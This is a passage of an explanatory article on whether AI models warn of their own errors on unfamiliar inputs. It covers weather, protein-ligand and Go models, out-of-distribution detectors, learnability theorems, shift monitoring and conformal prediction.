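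Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this comparison is unfair. Engineers train these AI models to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES simulates one possible outcome. Suppose today's conditions lead equally often to 34°C and 40°C, and the record is 38°C. A model trained this way would ideally forecast 37°C, so it would never predict a record even though one occurs half the time.

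Averaging explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. On days that reach 40°C, a forecast of the average is always 3 degrees too low. A forecast that picked one of the two outcomes at random would be right half the time and 6 degrees off otherwise, for a typical (root mean square) error of 4.2 degrees. So avoiding averages can't be the only reason HRES had smaller errors. However, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES also has much smaller errors on records than the average of the European centre's physics-based ensemble. Beating the AI models on this test therefore isn't clear evidence for physics over AI.

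Their own comparison used newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one average. In 2022, 39–45% of record-hot temperatures were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecast was, so forecasters had no warning of them. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the share was only 9–17%. WeatherNext 2's probabilities for records were also well calibrated. The physics-based ensemble's were too low, and 48% more records occurred than they implied.

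The size of this advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The main comparison used the European centre's current analysis of the weather. Against ERA5, an older reconstruction, the two kinds of model performed much more similarly, and their ranking varied with the measure and the time of day. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models did better again, but 50–52% of record temperatures were still above all their forecasts, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation. They tested only heat, in a single year, and left open whether the models can forecast cyclones beyond the historical record.

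The evidence is less favourable for cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested probabilistic models on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's location better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But its peak winds were typically too weak for the first several days, and the spread of its forecasts did not match its errors. Better training data may fix much of this. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model that also learned from a dedicated cyclone database, and reports that it predicts cyclone strength better than specialised physics-based models.

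### Molecules that should no longer fit

Many medicines are small molecules, called *ligands*, that attach to a particular site on a protein. *Co-folding* models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of the protein and the position of the ligand together. They are trained on structures that scientists measured in the laboratory. In one benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their measured position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

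In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested four of these models on proteins they had altered computationally so that the ligand should no longer fit. Their first example was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies energy in cells. Eleven of the protein's amino acids, its building blocks, touch the ATP. The researchers replaced all eleven in three different ways. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay attached.

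| Replacement for the eleven amino acids | ATP attached in simulation | Position predicted by the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | In the binding site |
| The smallest amino acid, which removes most attachments | 42% | Almost unchanged in all four |
| A bulky one, which fills the space | 0% | Still inside the site in two, still biased towards it in the others |
| Ones with opposite properties | 0% | Still in the site in all four |

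The first replacement is weak evidence against the models, since the simulation often kept ATP attached as well, but the other two are much stronger evidence. Three of the models gave similar results on a second protein, MEK1, which was not in their training data. The fourth misplaced MEK1's ligand even in the unaltered protein.

Masters and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the models' inputs. Before predicting a structure, most co-folding models search databases for related proteins. Changing eleven amino acids hardly affects which relatives the search finds. Much of the input therefore stays the same, and so does the prediction.

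In some of the predictions, atoms of the protein and the ligand overlapped, which is physically impossible. A chemist who inspected the structure would notice this, but someone screening thousands of molecules would need a program to check for it.

The models did respond to some changes. As the researchers added small chemical groups to a sugar molecule one at a time, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved it out of its binding site. Another model, Chai-1, moved it out after the first group, which Masters and colleagues describe as the expected response. But in their own simulation, the sugar stayed attached 81% of the time with one group added and 6% with two. Chai-1 appears to have moved the sugar too early, so a change in a model's output doesn't prove that the model has learned the physics.

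To see how common the problem was, the researchers made the same three kinds of alteration to 285 protein-ligand pairs and ran them through AlphaFold 3. In more than half of the pairs where it had originally placed the ligand correctly, it left the ligand in the same position after the alteration. Its confidence score did little to distinguish these cases from the others. Among pairs scoring above 80 out of 100, the ligand was in the original position in 78% of those with an intact protein and in 42% to 52% of those with a disrupted binding site. Nobody measured the altered proteins in a laboratory, so some of those ligands might really have stayed attached. But a user who kept only the high-scoring predictions would still have accepted many that were probably wrong.

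### When a model predicts its own error

A co-folding model's confidence score is a prediction of how accurate its structure is, not a softmax probability. A separate part of the network, trained together with the rest, produces the score. For each training example, the network predicts a structure, the training procedure calculates how closely it matches the measured one, and the confidence part learns to predict that accuracy. When someone uses the model on a protein with no measured structure, the model reports this predicted accuracy as its confidence. A score above 70 is usually considered high, and one above 90 very high.

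A confidence output of this kind is therefore also a learned estimate, in this case of accuracy, and it has the same limits as the prediction itself. It has to be trained on examples whose accuracy is known, and these exist only where someone has measured the structure.

Suppose the training data include 100 proteins similar to CDK2, and the model places ATP correctly in 95 of them. The confidence part will learn to give high scores to proteins of this kind. If someone then alters the binding site but the network's internal features hardly change, the model will still put ATP in the old position, and the confidence part will still rate that position highly. Training never penalised this because the data included no protein that looked like CDK2 but couldn't hold ATP.

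The wrong prediction and the wrong confidence score have the same cause, so they tend to occur together. This makes the score a poor warning when someone most needs one. Training the confidence part separately would not remove the problem if it learned from the same examples.

Learned confidence can still be very useful. Masters and colleagues note that AlphaFold's score has helped researchers separate good structures from bad ones and rigid parts of a protein from flexible ones. The training data includes both flexible regions and poor predictions, so the network can learn to recognize them. It should give low confidence when a new input resembles a past failure, but a high score is much more likely when the input resembles a past success and differs in some decisive detail.

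### Go positions that amateurs can read

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and a search then explores possible continuations. The network learned from games KataGo played against itself, which are its training distribution. Its estimated chance of winning is therefore another learned confidence output.

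In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97% of games against a 2022 version, even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, far more than the 64 or so it needs for superhuman play. The second program was not a strong player, but it exploited a kind of position in which KataGo misjudged whether a group of its own stones was safe. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that people can understand and reproduce this weakness, and can easily teach beginners to defend against it.

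KataGo selects moves mainly by how likely they seem to lead to a win. If it passed over a safe move that an amateur would have found, its search must have rated the losing move at least as highly. It therefore overestimated its winning chances when a correct estimate would have saved the game. Searching further ahead helps because KataGo may then foresee the loss of its stones, but it can still be too late to save them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. When both players have the same blind spot, neither exploits it, and the training games contain little evidence of the problem.

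In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of training games from the kind of position that had caused trouble. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against them. They also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker searched for weaknesses and KataGo learned to defend against that attacker.

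| KataGo version | Opponent | Positions examined per move | Opponent's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Attacker with a new kind of trick | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Attacker using the original weakness | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | Attacker using the original weakness | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last attacker from the same process | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

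The repairs made KataGo harder to beat, particularly when it had time to search, but they did not generalise well. Most of the successful attackers used small variations on the original attack. People find these variations about equally easy to handle, but each one seems to have been partly new to the network. The newly trained attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended version. The researchers also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the network design was the cause, but the same kind of attack beat that version too.

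These positions pose little practical danger in Go, because an ordinary opponent is unlikely to reach them by chance. The result matters more as a warning that adding examples to the training data to fix a known failure may teach a model those examples without teaching it the general rule. Only a test with new variations will show whether the model has learned the rule.

### Where the cases differ

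The time needed to check the answers varied widely. A Go player learns the result within the hour, and a forecaster sees the real storm within days. A hospital has the information in its records but has to look for it. A wildlife survey may never get the right answers unless someone labels the pictures by hand. An incorrect ligand position may go unnoticed until a laboratory experiment fails.

Whether the output includes a confidence estimate also matters. Users got none with FourCastNet's maps or when a sepsis alert failed to appear. The animal labels, ligand positions and Go moves did come with one, and there is evidence that it was misleading for the ligand positions and Go moves. The published accuracy for the animal labels doesn't show whether their confidence estimates were misleading too. Confidence may well have been lower at the worst sites, as it usually is on unfamiliar images.

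WeatherNext 2's forecasts of record heat are the clearest success for a model's own uncertainty estimates. Engineers trained the model to produce a range of outcomes and penalised it when the range was wrong. The inputs were also probably less unusual than "record heat" suggests. Wessel and colleagues defined a record separately for each place, month and time of day, so a temperature that is unprecedented in London in July may be ordinary in Madrid, and global training data contains many examples of such heat. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed storms comparable to their test cyclones from every ocean in the training data. Their model's forecasts partly recovered when they left strong storms in one ocean, which fits this explanation, although nobody has yet repeated the removal experiment with heatwaves and a probabilistic model.

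## Can a detector of unfamiliar inputs be added?

Engineers can add a detector to a classifier, and many detectors catch some unfamiliar inputs that a confidence threshold misses. No detector works on every kind of unfamiliar input, and mathematicians have proved that none can without assumptions about what those inputs are like. Most detectors also depend on the features the classifier has learned, so they fail when a familiar and an unfamiliar input produce the same features.

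A detector computes a score for each input. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the input as familiar, and otherwise it flags the input. Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, as in the earlier example with house numbers. The methods in this section score inputs one at a time, unlike monitoring, which analyzes whole batches.

### Scores from the logits

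The simplest score is the largest softmax probability. If z₁ to z_K are the logits for K classes, it is the largest value of

e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits, so some methods go back to the logits themselves. One uses the largest logit as the score. Another, the *energy score*, takes the logarithm of the sum on the bottom of the softmax formula:

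ln(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

The dog photograph from the first example had logits of 1 and 4, which gives an energy score of 4.05. The airplane had logits of 0.5 and 2.7, which gives 2.81. Logits of −9.5 and −7.3 would produce the same 90% confidence as the airplane's, but an energy score of −7.19. (Researchers usually define energy with the opposite sign, so that low energy means familiar.)

This extra information helps only if unfamiliar inputs really do have lower logits overall, which ordinary training does not ensure.

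A newer score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the largest logit and the others. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) proposed it after finding that familiar images tend to have one high logit and many low ones, while unfamiliar images have a flatter pattern. LogitGap can differ between images with the same softmax confidence. Logits of 5, 2 and 2 give a confidence of 91%, as do logits of 5, 2.7 and −3, but the average gaps are 3 and 5.15. Liang and colleagues report that LogitGap consistently outperformed other scores. They also prove that it accepts no more unfamiliar images than softmax confidence does, but only if the softmax temperature is above 2(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. For 1,000 classes that is 1,998, and the usual temperature is 1, so the proof has little bearing on ordinary use.

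Scores of this kind miss many unfamiliar inputs on difficult tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, tested 14 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, scores based on logits accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

### Distances between features

A second family of methods compares the features of a new input with the features of the training examples. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this with an average for each class. For an input with the feature list f, the squared distance to class c is

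(f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c).

Here μ_c is the average feature list of the training examples in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The detector finds the input's distance to the nearest class and flags the input if that distance is too large.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each difference relative to the normal variation. Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within a class. An input 4 units from the average on the first feature has a squared distance of (4/2)² = 4. An input only 2 units from the average on the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16, so it is much more unusual even though it is closer in raw units.

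The Mahalanobis distance assumes that every class forms a cloud of roughly the same shape. Nearest-neighbour methods avoid this assumption by storing the features of the training examples and measuring the distance from a new input to, say, the hundredth closest one. If a class forms two separate clusters, an input halfway between them is close to the class average but far from every actual example, so only the nearest-neighbour method would flag it.

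### Disagreement within an ensemble

Engineers can also train several networks on the same data and check whether they agree. They usually measure disagreement as the *entropy* of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K, entropy is −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K). It is zero when a network is certain and highest when the network gives every class the same probability.

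Suppose one network gives "dog" 90% and another gives "cat" 90%. Their average prediction is 50% for each class, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is 0.325, so the disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is 0.368. If both networks had given 50% to each class, the disagreement would be zero, because their predictions would match even though each was uncertain. It would also be zero if both gave an airplane a 90% probability of being a dog, so the ensemble would fail to detect that the airplane was unfamiliar.

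Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures uncertainty about which model is right. This uncertainty shrinks as engineers collect more familiar data, and with unlimited data it would disappear, although airplanes would still be just as foreign to the classifier. In an experiment with different classes, they trained a final layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated many possible versions of this layer. As they added training data, the versions became more alike and detection got worse, until it was nearly the same as with a single network.

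Their experiment trained only one layer, which enough data can determine almost completely, but full networks are harder to determine. The 50 ImageNet networks described earlier, which differed only in their random seed, disagreed about twice as often on an unfamiliar collection as on ordinary images of the same classes. So disagreement can still help detect unfamiliar inputs after training on more than a million photographs, although these networks disagreed on many ordinary images too.

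### Density models of the input

A classifier doesn't learn how common an input is, p(x), so an obvious remedy is to train a second model to estimate it. This *density model* learns from the training photographs without their labels, and the system flags any input to which the model assigns a low probability.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a density model can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than images from its training distribution. This seriously weakened the case for using density models as detectors, since such a detector would accept the unfamiliar images first. Hein and colleagues cited the result as a reason to retrain the classifier instead.

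This can happen even when the density model is accurate, because the most probable single outcome may be nothing like a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most likely sequence is 100 heads, which is more than 100 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But almost every real run contains roughly 70 heads, because there are so many such sequences. A detector that flagged improbable sequences would accept 100 heads and flag the ordinary runs. Researchers have therefore tried to test whether an input is *typical* instead, but Li and colleagues point out that different definitions of typical lead to different detectors, and there is no clear way to choose among them.

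They also argue that to decide whether an input is foreign, a detector needs the ratio p(x|foreign)/p(x), not p(x) alone. This ratio compares how common the input is among foreign inputs with how common it is among familiar ones, and a density model supplies only the denominator.

Their simplest example uses one measurement. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs flags measurements far from 0 in either direction and has an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left, gives larger measurements a higher anomaly score. Its AUROC is 0.92, the best possible in this example, because the foreign inputs happen to be on the right. If they had been on the left, it would have done far worse than guessing.

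The same conflict appeared with real images. Li and colleagues built a density model of a network's ImageNet features, then deliberately worsened its fit in steps, and detection improved each time. They also trained density models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities' faces, and the models that fitted the faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Training on sample outliers

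Ordinary training never penalises confidence on unfamiliar inputs, but engineers can add a penalty. In *outlier exposure*, they collect sample outliers, such as unrelated photographs, and train the classifier to give every class the same probability for each of them. The loss becomes

(average cross-entropy on familiar examples) + α × (average cross-entropy between the outputs for outliers and equal probabilities).

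The weight α sets how much the outliers affect training. With two classes, an outlier adds a penalty of 0.69 if the network gives each class 50%, and 1.20 if it gives one class 90%. Training therefore pushes the network's confidence on outliers towards 50%.

Hein and colleagues' noise training, described earlier, takes this approach. The table compares their ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the noise-trained one. The threshold again accepts 95% of each network's own test images.

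| Unfamiliar images | Confidence, ordinary | Confidence, noise-trained | Share that pass, ordinary | Share that pass, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 81.8% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Objects from 100 other classes | 76.4% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.7% |

The improvement on house numbers is large, even though the network had seen none in training. It also did not reduce accuracy: the error on ordinary test photographs was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% before. But there was no improvement on photographs of other objects or of classrooms. Hein and colleagues found it harder to lower confidence on images whose structure resembles that of the training photographs. A person checking a folder of results is also most likely to overlook these images.

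Even the protection against noise depended on which noise pictures were used in training. In a simpler version, the researchers trained the network on unaltered noise pictures. Its confidence on new noise fell to 10%, but the researchers could raise it to 98.5% by adjusting the pixels to mislead the network. In the version in the table, training included noise pictures altered to raise the network's confidence, and the same attack raised it to only 11.2%.

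Real photographs make more realistic outliers, but training on them can make a network less accurate. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, it became better at detecting most collections of new classes, though not handwritten digits. However, its accuracy on altered images of the familiar classes fell by more than 10%. A network trained to be unsure about a wide range of photographs may also become unsure about a dog in fog. Hein and colleagues did not report accuracy on altered images, so their retraining may also have lowered it.

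An extra class for "neither" also depends on the chosen examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "neither". It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. This approach works if engineers know roughly what will turn up. A wildlife project could include vehicles and people among its examples of "neither", but it can't include a species that nobody expects to find.

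### Do these methods ask the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a trained classifier all have a basic flaw that better formulas can't remove. Distance methods test whether the features are unusual, and logit methods test whether the classifier's choice of label is uncertain, but neither tests whether the input came from a different population.

In one experiment, a network trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) reached 95% accuracy. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance then separated pictures of dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so dogs produced almost the same features as cats.

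To measure how much information the features of larger networks contained, the researchers used what they call an *oracle*, a simple linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar examples, so if even the oracle can't separate the two groups, a detector that uses the same features has little chance. The familiar images came from ImageNet, and the hardest unfamiliar set, ImageNet-OOD, contained objects of other classes. The oracle made errors on this set with every network. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. A more flexible oracle might have done better, so this result is not a strict limit.

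The gap between the oracle and the best real detector was also large, so the features often contained the necessary information but the detectors failed to use it. To see why, suppose a network has 100 unrelated features, and a foreign image differs from the familiar ones by four standard deviations on one of them. A detector that used only this feature would have an AUROC above 0.99, but one that added up the squared differences over all 100 features would have an AUROC of only about 0.77, because normal variation in the other 99 hides most of the difference.

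Choosing the right features therefore helps a great deal, but it requires examples of the unfamiliar images. Using such examples to choose the most useful directions among the features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on pictures of textures and on photographs of plants and animals. Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar input may make it worse at detecting other kinds.

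Logit methods do not distinguish low confidence caused by an unfamiliar input from low confidence caused by an ambiguous one. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, which lowers the network's confidence in any one label. Logit scores separated these familiar pictures from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks can also be confident about unfamiliar images. In a collection of texture photographs, they were as confident about the striped ones as about familiar images, so logit scores did no better than chance at separating the two.

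Combining the two kinds of score doesn't reliably help. A simple sum of the Mahalanobis and softmax scores improved detection of textures for some networks but had no clear advantage on the other collections. If a network produces the same features for a dog and a cat, it also produces the same logits, so combining the scores can't help tell the two apart.

The objection is a convincing argument against expecting guarantees from a detector, but a weaker argument against using one, because many unfamiliar inputs do produce unusual features or low confidence. The ImageNet-pretrained networks described earlier separated several small image collections from one another almost perfectly, and Li and colleagues agree that pretraining on many classes generally helps. Their hardest tests use unfamiliar classes that are close to the familiar ones. A system that mainly has to reject blank frames or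 the wrong type of scan has an easier task.

They also point out that flagging every unfamiliar input may not be desirable. Engineers design image networks to give the same answer when an object moves across the picture or the lighting changes. The better a network does this, the less its output reveals about such changes. A hospital that buys a new scanner would rather have correct diagnoses than a warning on every image.

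### Detecting errors instead

Many users care more about whether the answer is wrong than whether the input is unfamiliar. The two often occur together, but not always, as the cat-and-dog classifier shows.

| Picture and answer | Detector of unfamiliar inputs should | Detector of errors should |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog, labelled "dog" | Accept | Accept |
| Blurry dog from the usual collection, labelled "cat" | Accept | Flag |
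| Cartoon cat, labelled "cat" | Flag | Accept |
| Airplane, labelled "dog" | Flag | Flag |

Shin and Kim tested how well 19 existing scores and their own method, CANARY, ranked right answers above wrong ones. They used ImageNet classifiers and 77 altered or unusual versions of the test data: 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and a set of artistic renditions. Every picture showed an object from the ImageNet classes, so each had a correct answer. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the networks.

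| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

On all three networks, softmax confidence distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than the three methods designed for unfamiliar inputs. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance was worse than guessing, so the features of wrong answers tended to be more normal than those of right ones.

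CANARY keeps softmax confidence and adds information from the features that confidence discards. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, but for any given input, small changes in them affect confidence along one direction and have almost no effect along the other 767. Most of the class information in those 767 directions was redundant when combined with confidence, but it still helped to check whether the leftover part of the features looked normal for the predicted class.

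CANARY first finds the 512 directions along which the features of correctly labelled training images vary most, and removes them. On ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 dimensions. It then measures the distance from the new image's leftover features to those of the hundredth-nearest training image in the predicted class. Next, it converts both this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, by comparing them with those of correctly labelled validation images. The final score is

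w · ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) · ln(typicality percentile).

The researchers chose the weight w on ordinary validation images. It was between 0.70 and 0.95, so confidence always counts for more than typicality. Suppose w is 0.9. An image at the 40th percentile for confidence and the 2nd for typicality scores −1.22, while an image at the 35th percentile for confidence and the 50th for typicality scores −1.01. Confidence alone would rank the first image higher, but CANARY ranks it lower because its leftover features are so unusual.

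Across five networks and 77 versions of the data, CANARY matched or improved on softmax confidence in 382 of 385 conditions, measured by how far the ranking is from perfect over all rates of abstention. Measured by AUROC, it did so in 379 conditions, and in the worst case it lowered the AUROC by 0.0002.

But the improvements were small. On ViT-B/16, the average AUROC rose by 0.0008, so a random right answer outranks a random wrong one in about eight more comparisons per 10,000. On EfficientNet-B4, where softmax confidence was weaker, it rose by 0.0088, or about 88 more per 10,000. The average distance from a perfect ranking fell by less than 1% on the first network and by 11% on the second. The 385 conditions are also not independent, because most use the same photographs with different corruptions. And because CANARY gives confidence most of the weight, it is unlikely to do much worse than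 confidence alone. The result is still useful, since CANARY needs no retraining or examples of unfamiliar inputs and adds about 50 millionths of a second per image.

Shin and Kim found that CANARY helped more when a model's ordinary confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Of two ViT-B/16 models with the same design and pretraining, the one whose confidence ranked answers better on normal images gained 0.08 points of AUROC, while the other gained 0.42. An engineer can therefore estimate from ordinary validation data whether CANARY is worth adding.

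CANARY only partly answers Li and colleagues, because it aims to detect errors and its tests included no foreign classes. It also has the weakness that their experiment with dogs revealed. If a wrongly labelled image has features typical of the wrong class, the leftover part looks normal and the score stays high. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and suggest that fixing it would require information from outside these features, such as the raw image.

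### What the theorems rule out

Learning theory offers a way to ask whether a better detector could ever solve the problem. A task is *learnable* if some algorithm, given enough examples, can get as close as desired to the best available solution. Ordinary classification can be learnable whatever the data look like, as long as the test data come from the training distribution and the set of possible models is not too flexible. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is harder because the detector must separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones with examples of only the familiar ones.

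Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can succeed for every possible combination of familiar and foreign data. One obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose a classifier was trained on huskies but not wolves, and some photographs could show either animal. If nearly all such photographs sent to the system show huskies, it should accept them, and if nearly all show wolves, it should flag them. The training photographs, all of huskies, are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can use them to determine which policy is right.

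Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an input that falls in a gap could belong to either group. Fang and colleagues proved that detection remains unlearnable in this case for a broad range of models. For standard fully connected networks, it becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs meet this condition, but that helps little in practice because there are so many possible pictures. If each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 360,000 digits.

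These worst-case results rule out a universal detector, but they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular collection of images. Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable. In one, there are a limited number of familiar distributions, and for each of them a single model can be nearly as good as possible both at labelling familiar inputs and at rejecting every kind of foreign input under consideration. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different situations.

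Part of the difficulty comes from the definition of "learnable", which requires one fixed number of training examples to be enough for every distribution. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a weaker definition. It lets an algorithm keep collecting examples for as long as a particular distribution requires, provided it eventually stops with a good detector.

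Even then, detection may be unreliable when familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that if a share α of inputs is foreign, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α) in every such case. With 10% foreign inputs, that limit is 9%, compared with an error rate of 10% for a system that has no detector and accepts everything.

Detection becomes learnable under the weaker definition if engineers know a minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs. The detector accepts any input within that distance of a training example and flags the rest. Suppose the minimum distance is 0.6 and the training examples are at 1, 2 and 4. The detector accepts everything from 0.4 to 2.6 and from 3.4 to 4.6. It never accepts a foreign input, because none can be that close to a familiar one. It wrongly flags a familiar input at 3, but such false alarms become rarer as more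 examples fill the gaps. If engineers also know a limit on how widely the familiar inputs are spread, detection is learnable under the stricter definition as well. Garov and Chaudhuri obtained similar results when the probability density of either group changes smoothly enough.

The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If a detector accepts anything within half a unit of a training example, covering a line 10 units long takes at least 10 examples. Covering a region 10 units long in each of ten dimensions takes more than 10 billion. Photographs have far more dimensions, although they fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

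Using a network's features reduces the number of dimensions, but the guarantee then requires the minimum distance to exist between the features. For the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The guarantee therefore would not apply, no matter how many more pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks the engineers collected.

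## What can users do when the model gives no warning?

Safeguards outside the model can catch some failures that its own confidence doesn't reveal. Users can compare batches of new data with old data, ask for a set of possible answers instead of one, plan a default for strange inputs, or check a sample of answers against the truth. Checking inputs alone can show that the data have changed, but users need correct answers for some of the new cases to tell reliably whether the model's answers have got worse.

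### Testing a whole batch

The detectors in the previous section judge one input at a time. A batch test compares a group of inputs, such as last month's, with the training inputs, so it can detect changes that no single input would show. For example, one 70-year-old patient is unremarkable, but a batch test could detect a rise in the share of patients over 60 from 50% to 80%.

The *population stability index*, which lenders use to monitor credit scores, divides a measurement into ranges and adds up

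(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

over all of them. For the change in patients' ages, this gives 0.42. By convention, a value above 0.1 counts as a significant shift. Another test trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and reports a shift if the classifier does better than guessing.

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) applied both of these tests and a third to supply-chain records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The records were used for eight tasks, such as predicting an order's payment terms or the office that handles it. All three tests detected a shift on every task, but the harm ranged from almost none to very severe. Lee measured harm by how often a set of likely answers stopped including the right one. The correlation between the test results and the harm was at most 0.19, where 0 means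 no relation and 1 a perfect one.

Eight tasks are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Lee also counted a stability index above 0.002 as a detected shift, which is a very low threshold, since a share that moves from 50% to 53% gives 0.0036. The classifier's result is more informative because it separated old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time, and a test near its maximum on every task can't rank the tasks by harm.

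### Harmful and harmless shifts

A batch test can't rank harm well because harm depends on which cases become more common. Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients under 60 and 75% of older ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 85%. Accuracy falls to 79% if the share of older patients rises to 80%, but rises to 91% if the share of younger patients does. The stability index is 0.42 in both cases.

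*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in *tabular foundation models*, which are networks pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of labelled examples, these models predict the labels of new rows without further training. On one dataset of income records, accuracy was 9.4 points higher on the shifted data than on the original, yet 12 of the 15 existing detection methods tested raised an alarm on practically every batch.

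The researchers' own monitor, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the incoming batch while still labeling a small set of familiar rows correctly. These aims conflict if the batch resembles the familiar rows, and the network gets worse on those rows. If the batch is very different, the network can achieve both aims, so an unusually low loss on the familiar rows triggers the alarm. To decide what counts as unusually low, the researchers first run the procedure on 50 batches of familiar data.

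The researchers tested CALD with two tabular models on 14 datasets, seven of which had a harmful shift, meaning that accuracy dropped by more than 4.8 points. With the better model for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of the batches in six of these seven and 71% in the other. On the harmless shifts, it raised no alarm at least 92% of the time on four datasets but raised false alarms almost constantly on two. These figures somewhat overstate CALD's performance, because the researchers chose one setting for each dataset using known shifted data. When they fixed that setting in advance, CALD with one of the two models detected 80% of harmful batches on average but raised false alarms on half of the harmless ones.

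Also requiring a drop in the model's confidence raised the 50% to 83%, while detection of harmful batches fell only to 77%. But this requirement brings back the original weakness, because an overconfident model would suppress true alarms. In Lee's study, the model became more confident on exactly the three tasks where the harm was worst.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should include the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 80%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which needs a trained model and calibration cases, which are labelled cases that the model did not train on.

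Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, and the user has ten calibration photographs. Each photograph's score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label, so a high score means that the correct label got a low probability. From lowest to highest, the ten scores might be 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.65 and 0.90.

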